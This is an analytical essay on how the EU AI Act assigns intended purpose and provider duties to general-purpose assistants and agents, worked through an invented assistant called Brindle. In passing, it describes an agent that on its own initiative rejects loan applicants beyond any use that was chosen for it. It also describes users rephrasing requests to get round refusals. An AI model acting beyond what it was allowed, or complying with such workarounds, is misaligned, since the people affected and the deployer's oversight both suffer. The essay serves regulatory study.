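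If the maker has excluded recruitment and the parent is not a provider, nobody has a provider's duties towards the rejected nannies. This gap is tolerable while each parent is hiring one nanny. It would matter more if the parent published a "nanny picker" based on the same prompt and thousands of families used it. But the parent would then be supplying a system to others, and the definition of a provider includes people who do so free of charge.

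### An agent that finds its own way to a high-risk use

An *AI agent* uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Suppose the bank gives an agent access to the lending department's mailbox, and an employee types "Clear the backlog by Friday". The agent reads 400 loan applications, estimates which applicants are likely to repay, forwards their applications to a loan officer and sends everyone else a refusal. It has evaluated people's creditworthiness, although neither the maker, the bank nor the employee chose that use.

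Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because the agent's purpose emerges from its behaviour rather than from anyone's decision to deploy it for that purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces the difficulty to the Act's assumptions that systems have clear boundaries at deployment, that their risks stay fairly stable, and that people along the supply chain have distinct roles.

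In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude's job was to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit, but it also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Models have improved greatly since then, so this mistake is weak evidence about current agents. But a better agent can find more ways to reach a goal, and some may involve high-risk uses.

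A prompt takes effect within seconds, but a provider must complete the conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system into service. It therefore makes little sense for a prompt to trigger the provider's duties. They could instead be triggered by an earlier decision that was deliberate and can be reversed, such as a bank's decision to let an AI agent read loan applications and send refusals. If the agent could read the applications but not answer them, the bank might still have a backlog, but the agent could not refuse anyone a loan.

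### Linked systems judged by their combined purpose

Some of these cases are covered by paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which linked programs can count as one system. Suppose the bank buys one program to read payslips, another to summarise applications and a third to calculate scores, each from a different company. Their joint outputs materially influence who gets a loan, so the exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not apply to the payslip reader.

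Paragraph 76 keeps the exemption for procedural components that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into outputs that materially influence an individual case. A program that only gives each application a file number would probably remain exempt, but the payslip reader would not, because the score depends on the income it reports.

Paragraph 75 requires that an agent's linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". Nobody intended the mailbox agent to assess borrowers, so it might fall outside the rule. But the start of the paragraph lists joint outputs as an alternative to a combined purpose, and the agent's outputs decided hundreds of applications. The Commission should say which condition applies to agents.

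BSA objects that the rule imposes high-risk duties on a low-risk developer because of what other companies do with its product. The maker of the payslip reader does not control the bank's decision and may not know about it. BSA also complains that "material influence" has no reliable limit and could extend to an entire business process.

The objection assumes that the component's maker would be responsible for the combined system, which the draft does not say. The bank assembled the parts for lending, so it is the natural provider, and the maker of the payslip reader would owe it information under Article 25(4). But a component that loses its exemption could look like a high-risk system by itself, so BSA has good reason to want this clarified. Dropping the rule would be worse, because a bank could then avoid the high-risk tier by buying its scoring system in pieces.

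### When an update makes a new system

Systems also change through updates. Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The Act treats the modified system as a new system that needs a new assessment.

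Schnurr gives the example of a retailer with a program assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer just extended the program to all its vacancies, retrained it on the past year's applications or lowered the cut-off for the shortlist.

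A provider can avoid some reassessments by planning for many later changes when it does the initial assessment. Small updates could still add up unnoticed, so Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of their combined effect.

An update to one system can also affect other systems that have not changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program rates patients' risk before surgery, and a different company's program uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first company recalibrates its ratings as planned, it has probably not made a substantial modification, but the alarms may become less reliable.

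If a general assistant's maker kept it out of the high-risk tier, there is no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. For general-purpose models, the test is numerical. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company can become the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using a third of the original training computation. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, so a bank that fine-tuned the whole model would need about 12 trillion to reach that threshold. If its loan files contained 100 million tokens, it would use less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount. The bank could therefore have a new high-risk system even though the model would not count as new.

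### Ferrario's test of identity

Ferrario treats updates as part of a philosophical question about when a changed thing is still the same thing. The analysis starts from a 2009 account by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who identify an artifact by its technical function and its context, including the principle on which it works and the normal arrangement of its parts. On this account, an aeroplane can get new parts and remain the same aeroplane.

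In Ferrario's version for AI, trustworthiness represents the context. A system remains the same over time if and only if it keeps the same:

- **technical function**, meaning its core operation, such as sorting patients by priority
- **trustworthiness profile**, meaning the requirements it must meet to work properly in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability
- **trustworthiness level**, meaning an overall grade for how well it meets them

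The level changes in steps, for example from high to medium, so a small drop in accuracy does not turn a system into a new one.

Ferrario applies the test to a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make other changes without the provider's direct oversight. The provider insists that the program is still the same, but many clinicians disagree, and some no longer trust it.

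Under Ferrario's test, the fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, so the original system no longer exists unless the provider planned for them. Ferrario also infers from the retraining that the level probably fell. That inference is less convincing because accuracy stays stable in the example, but the changed profile is enough for the conclusion.

Under this test, an update that raised a system's level from medium to high would also create a new system, so a provider might have to reassess a product because it had become safer. The test also does not identify who is responsible. If the engineers' changes alone amounted to a substantial modification, the hospital would become the provider of its version under Article 25(1)(b). The original provider would remain responsible for the versions its other customers use.

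The bank changed the assistant's purpose without changing the model's code. The assistant has the same technical function, generating text from prompts, but a different profile. It had to write clearly when it drafted letters, but now that it scores borrowers, it has to predict repayment accurately and treat different groups fairly. The bank therefore has a new system under Ferrario's test, which is consistent with Article 25(1)(c).

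This result holds only if the lending requirements were not part of the assistant's original profile. If the maker offered the assistant for any task, those requirements arguably were part of it, in which case the system is still the same. So Ferrario's test cannot replace the Paragraph 12 rule, because someone has to determine the original purpose before applying the test.

### Control, knowledge or profit

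The best reason to hold whoever controls a use responsible for it is that they can change or stop it, and so prevent the harm. The bank chooses the lending criteria, the data and the cut-off score, so it should answer for them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the providers of foundation models from fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and the bank is both an integrator and a deployer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. The bank does not control the model behind the assistant, and if the maker replaces it, every applicant's score may change overnight. The maker should be responsible for warning the bank, and the bank for checking the scores again.

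Knowledge matters because someone who knows about a risk can easily warn others, and the duty to disclose known failure modes follows this principle. But if responsibility depended mainly on knowledge, companies would benefit from not looking for risks. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to make a company that modifies a system tell the original provider, and that a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor every use. Requiring the bank to notify the maker would take little effort and make it harder for the maker to plead ignorance.

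The argument from profit is that a company that gains from a risky use should bear its costs, because otherwise it has a reason to allow too much of it. This principle is good for deciding who should compensate a wrongly rejected borrower, but poor for deciding who should carry out the conformity assessment. An asylum office makes no profit from assessing claims, yet it has enormous power over the people who make them. A maker that charges a flat subscription earns the same whether a customer uses its model to score borrowers or write poems.

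Control is therefore the best basis for the provider's duties. It supports holding makers to their own descriptions, since they control what they publish, but it also counts against letting a written exclusion alone decide who is responsible. A maker that excludes a use in writing may still knowingly let banks use its system for credit scoring, and keep collecting their subscriptions, when it could block them. That maker has control, knowledge and profit, but under Article 25 the provider's duties would still fall on the banks alone.

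## One assistant judged by each test

A company that wants to classify its assistant needs to know how much the classification depends on the choice of test. The example below applies six tests to one assistant. The company, the assistant and the usage figures are invented.

### The invented assistant

Brindle is a chat assistant with 10 million conversations a month in the EU. In 0.3% of them (30,000), an employer has it rank job applicants, and in 0.05% (5,000), a teacher has it grade essays. About 20% are for drafting letters, and in 0.01% a user asks for advice on how to vote. Brindle complies with all four kinds of request, and its answers look competent.

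The sales page offers help with "anything you can put into words". Its one success story is about a warehouse manager who pasted in 200 applications, listed what she wanted and had a shortlist by lunchtime. The usage policy forbids "automated hiring decisions" and doesn't mention grading or elections. The engineers built Brindle for office correspondence and never planned for the other three uses. The marketing department added the story after the manager wrote in.

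About 2,000 employers come back every month and account for 24,000 of the 30,000 rankings. Most of the teachers try grading only once.

The essay marks in this example count towards pupils' final grades, and the European Commission treats such marks differently from feedback that only helps pupils learn. Under its draft guidelines, a program that corrects a pupil's pronunciation is not high-risk, but a learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades.

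The table shows whether each use counts as one of Brindle's purposes under each test. In the last column, "yes" means only that Brindle can do it.

| Use | Article 3(12), from the documents | Paragraph 12 rule | Designer intention | Use plan | Typical use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking applicants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
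| Grading essays | Doubtful | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Voting advice | Probably not | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |

### Where the tests disagree

All the tests give the same result for letters, which are not a high-risk use anyway. Designer intention is the only test under which ranking applicants is not an intended purpose. Brindle's promotional material includes this use in the success story, which is enough to make it an intended purpose under Article 3(12).

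The ban on automated hiring decisions does not help the company, because the warehouse manager made the decision herself. Under the Commission's draft, a system counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others.

The success story also communicates a use plan, since it describes a goal and the steps to reach it. Under the ICE theory, the company would also need evidence that the rankings are good, and it has none. The "yes" in that column therefore means only that customers have received a plan they can follow.

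Whether ranking is a typical use depends on how "typical" is defined. Ranking makes up a tiny share of all conversations, but the 2,000 employers who return every month are a stable group. It would not qualify under a test that counted only what most users do.

The "no" under designer intention holds only if the engineers' aims are the only ones that count. The marketing department clearly hoped that employers would use Brindle for hiring, and whoever wrote the usage policy must have expected some of them to. People in a company have different aims, so this test needs a rule about whose aims count.

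Grading essays is a harder case. "Anything you can put into words" covers grading if a general claim includes every specific use, but the company has not described grading or its context, so Article 3(12) leaves the answer in doubt. The Paragraph 12 rule resolves that doubt against the company because it presents Brindle broadly, excludes no educational uses and could easily foresee that teachers would try it for grading. The engineers did not plan for grading, the company has published no method for it, and no stable group of teachers relies on it.

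Voting advice is the only use for which the Paragraph 12 rule gives no clear answer. Taken alone, the rule would include it, because nothing in Brindle's materials excludes it. But according to paragraph 442 of the Commission's draft, Annex III covers only systems developed for use in the context of an election or referendum, and Brindle was built for letters. Article 3(12) probably excludes voting advice for the same reason. Evidence that Brindle had changed people's votes would not settle the matter, because the Commission considers a system's actual effect on voters immaterial.

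One high-risk purpose is enough to make a system high-risk, so Brindle would be high-risk under every test except designer intention. The company would have to make different changes to avoid that classification under each of the other five.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each change below starts from the original case. The table follows the verdict on ranking applicants, where most of the movement occurs.

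| Test | Original case | Success story removed | Refusals added | Version sold by a recruitment firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(12) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Paragraph 12 rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer intention | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use plan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Typical use | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the company removes the success story, two verdicts change. Only the broad slogan still covers hiring, so the answer under Article 3(12) becomes as doubtful as it is for grading. The company also stops communicating a plan for ranking, although recruiters who learned the method can keep teaching it to each other. The 2,000 employers will probably not notice the changed web page, so typical use stays the same. The answer under the Paragraph 12 rule is still yes because Brindle's materials remain broad and do not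 exclude ranking.

Suppose the company leaves the story up but trains Brindle to refuse ranking requests, which stops 90% of the rankings. That leaves 3,000 a month, or 0.03% of conversations, so ranking is now rarer than grading. Whether it is still a typical use depends on who still does it. A few hundred recruiters who have learned to rephrase their requests would still be a stable group. The published plan now fails nine times out of ten, so the company can no longer reasonably tell customers that it works.

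The refusals prevent 27,000 rankings a month, but they do not change the verdict under Article 3(12) or the Paragraph 12 rule, since both depend on the company's materials. This is odd, because deleting one web page would at least have put the Article 3(12) verdict in doubt.

The refusals do not change the result of the capability test either. If each rephrased request had an independent 10% chance of success, a tester who tried ten versions would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one ranking. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it. With thirty applications in each, the remaining rankings would still cover 90,000 applications a month.

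Finally, suppose a recruitment firm licenses the original Brindle and sells it under its own name as a shortlisting tool. For hiring, the answer is now yes under every test. The result of the designer intention test changes for the first time, because the firm designed this version for hiring. For grading, the answer under the Paragraph 12 rule changes from yes to no, because the firm presents its version as a tool for one task.

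The firm takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 whether or not Brindle was already high-risk. If it was, putting a new name on the product is enough to trigger them, according to the European Commission, although a contract may allocate the duties differently. DLA Piper's view that users define the purpose of a general tool fits this firm much better than it fits a deputy head, because the firm has written down its chosen purpose and sells the product for it.

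The resale also affects Brindle itself. Contracts count under paragraph 12, so an agreement that licenses Brindle for shortlisting is evidence against its maker even if the sales page never mentions hiring.

Ferrario lists resold products as a case where regulators must decide whether two systems are the same. By Ferrario's test, Brindle and the firm's version are different systems because their purposes differ, so the firm could not rely on tests of Brindle's letters to show that its shortlists are fair. Treating them as different systems is sensible when regulators approve products, but could be dangerous when they issue warnings. If the firm's version ranked women lower, Brindle probably would too, and a regulator should check both, however they are labelled.

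The Paragraph 12 rule and the capability test give different results on grading after the resale, because the firm's version can still grade essays but the firm sells it only for shortlisting. That counts against BSA's complaint that the two tests are the same. None of the three changes makes the tests differ on ranking, because the materials cover ranking in every version and never exclude it. The company needs a better statement of Brindle's purpose to exclude ranking from it.

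### Methods for writing the purpose down

*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for describing what an AI system is for. It compares seven existing ways of documenting AI, including Google's model cards, and finds that none records the type of product or whether the AI system is a safety component, either of which can decide the system's risk tier.

Hupont and colleagues' card has a diagram and a table. The diagram uses the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard way to draw how people use software. A rectangle marks the limits of the system, stick figures outside it stand for people or other systems, and ovals inside it show what people can do with it. The table has fields for the context of use, the main user, the people affected, the area of application, the normal course of events and foreseeable misuses. They recommend at most 100 words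 each for the context and the scope.

Hupont and colleagues' main example is a phone app that describes a blind person's surroundings. The user wears goggles with a camera, presses a button and hears what is nearby, including the names of friends whose faces the app has stored. On the card, they listed two areas of application. Social assistance was not high-risk, but they put the face recognition under remote biometric identification, which was. They concluded that a provider who wanted a low-risk product should remove face recognition. Removing the feature is a stronger response than the written warning against using the camera at work in Hupont and Gómez's smiling-camera example.

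There is little evidence that the cards work. Six people designed them in a two-day workshop, and 11 scientists who contribute to EU digital policy then answered a questionnaire. The five sample cards cover the phone app, the camera, a music recommender, a driver monitor and a program that watches students during exams. Each has a fairly specific use, so the samples give little indication of how a card would work for an assistant like Brindle.

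Several cards can share one diagram, so Brindle's maker could write one card for everyday writing and others for hiring, teaching and elections, where permitted and excluded uses are close together. A single oval labelled "answer a request" would be a mistake, because nobody's goal is to have a request answered, and a card for that use would be as uninformative as Brindle's slogan. Hupont and colleagues can give the phone app one main use, "describe scene", that includes all the others because describing a scene is the user's goal.

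Other groups are working on similar documents. *AI Cards* (2024) proposes describing each use in one form for people and another for computers, which could make contradictions between a company's documents easier to find. According to tcworld's *Share your AI use case*, the European standards body ETSI is collecting real use cases to develop documentation templates, including for general-purpose models. Companies that submit a case receive finished documentation in return.

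### A poor statement and a good one

Brindle's maker might be tempted to write something like this:

> Brindle is a versatile assistant that helps people and organisations do more with words. It is not designed for high-risk uses. Customers are responsible for using it lawfully and for reviewing its output.

No conversation could prove the first sentence wrong. The second doesn't forbid anything, and an employer would have to read Annex III to find out what it refers to. The third gives customers a duty without listing the uses the company rules out.

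A better statement would follow Ferrario's advice to report technical, user and social functions separately. It would also take from the cards the idea of naming the users, the setting and the foreseeable misuses:

> Brindle's technical function is to generate text in reply to typed requests and pasted documents. It has no voice mode and cannot send messages. Its user functions are to help office staff, teachers and private individuals draft, edit, translate and summarise text and to explain general topics to them, within the limits below. Employers may have Brindle write up a job advertisement from duties and qualifications they supply. They may not have it score, rank, compare or filter applicants, or decide what qualifications a job needs, even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants may use it to improve their own CVs. Brindle may comment on pupils' drafts but may not propose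 marks that count towards a grade. It may explain when, where and how to vote but may not recommend a party or candidate. For its social function, we present Brindle as a writing aid, never as a recruiter, examiner or political adviser. Brindle declines at least 95% of the requests in a published test set for each excluded use. For every new version, we publish the results and our estimate of how often people still use it for excluded purposes.

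A complete statement would treat credit scoring, asylum claims and the other relevant parts of Annex III the same way. The company would also have to remove the success story and replace the slogan, because otherwise its sales page would contradict the statement.

A conversation, a test result or a web page could prove almost any line of this statement false. The words "even if a person makes the final decision" close the gap in the old usage policy. The description of the technical function would be useless alone, because the function is the same for a letter and a shortlist, but a regulator can learn from it that Brindle cannot reject applicants by email.

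The line on social functions is easy to overlook. If customers saw "Meet your new hiring partner" on the start screen, many would ignore an exclusion stated elsewhere. Testers should also tell Brindle to act as a strict recruiter and check whether it still refuses, since Ferrario warns that language models readily take on such roles.

The company allows users to write up job advertisements with Brindle. This use is exempt from the high-risk tier but may still be on the Annex III list, so the company might have to document the exemption and register Brindle. It could avoid this by excluding job advertisements too, but that would annoy many offices.

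If the company put this statement in all its materials, Brindle would probably no longer be high-risk under Article 3(12) or the Paragraph 12 rule. A capability test would still classify it as high-risk because it could still rank applicants, so the two tests would then give different answers on ranking too. But if the company published the statement without adding the refusals, the 2,000 employers could keep using Brindle as before.

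### What a regulator would need to see

A regulator could not test the statement just by reading it. Ferrario's checklist for comparing high-risk systems suggests several useful records, including explicit exclusions, incident histories and version numbers. For Brindle, a regulator would need at least the following:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of all sales pages, guides, policies and contracts | Whether the exclusions were consistent at a given time | Whether customers read them or Brindle enforces them |
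| Records of why the company added features and training data | Whether it improved Brindle for an excluded use | That it had no such aim, if the records are silent |
| Refusal tests with varied wording, run by outsiders | How often Brindle declines those requests | How it responds to wording nobody tried |
| Tests with permitted requests, such as improving a CV | Whether the refusals also block legitimate users | Whether excluded requests get through |
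| Estimated numbers of excluded uses | Roughly how common each use is, and whether it is growing | Whether an applicant lost an interview or a mark went on a report |
| Complaints and incident reports | That a particular harm probably occurred | That harm is rare, since applicants may not know that an employer used Brindle |
| A log linking each test to a version of Brindle | Whether the evidence concerns the product now on sale | How the next version will behave |

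The regulator should check the documents first because they are easy to check. If the success story is still online, the regulator hardly needs other evidence to classify Brindle. If the documents are consistent, the refusal tests and usage estimates matter more, because they show whether the exclusion has any effect. They still might not change Brindle's legal classification under the current draft.

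Usage estimates need care because the excluded uses are so rare. Suppose that 3,000 of 10 million conversations still rank applicants despite the refusals. The company's automatic classifier finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. It would flag 2,700 conversations that rank applicants and about 100,000 that don't, so fewer than 3 in every 100 flags would be correct. If the company published the total number of flags as its estimate, the problem would look more than thirty times as large as it is.

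If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly three quarters of its flags would be correct. A regulator should therefore ask for the classifier's error rates along with the total, and have people check a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, with personal details removed.
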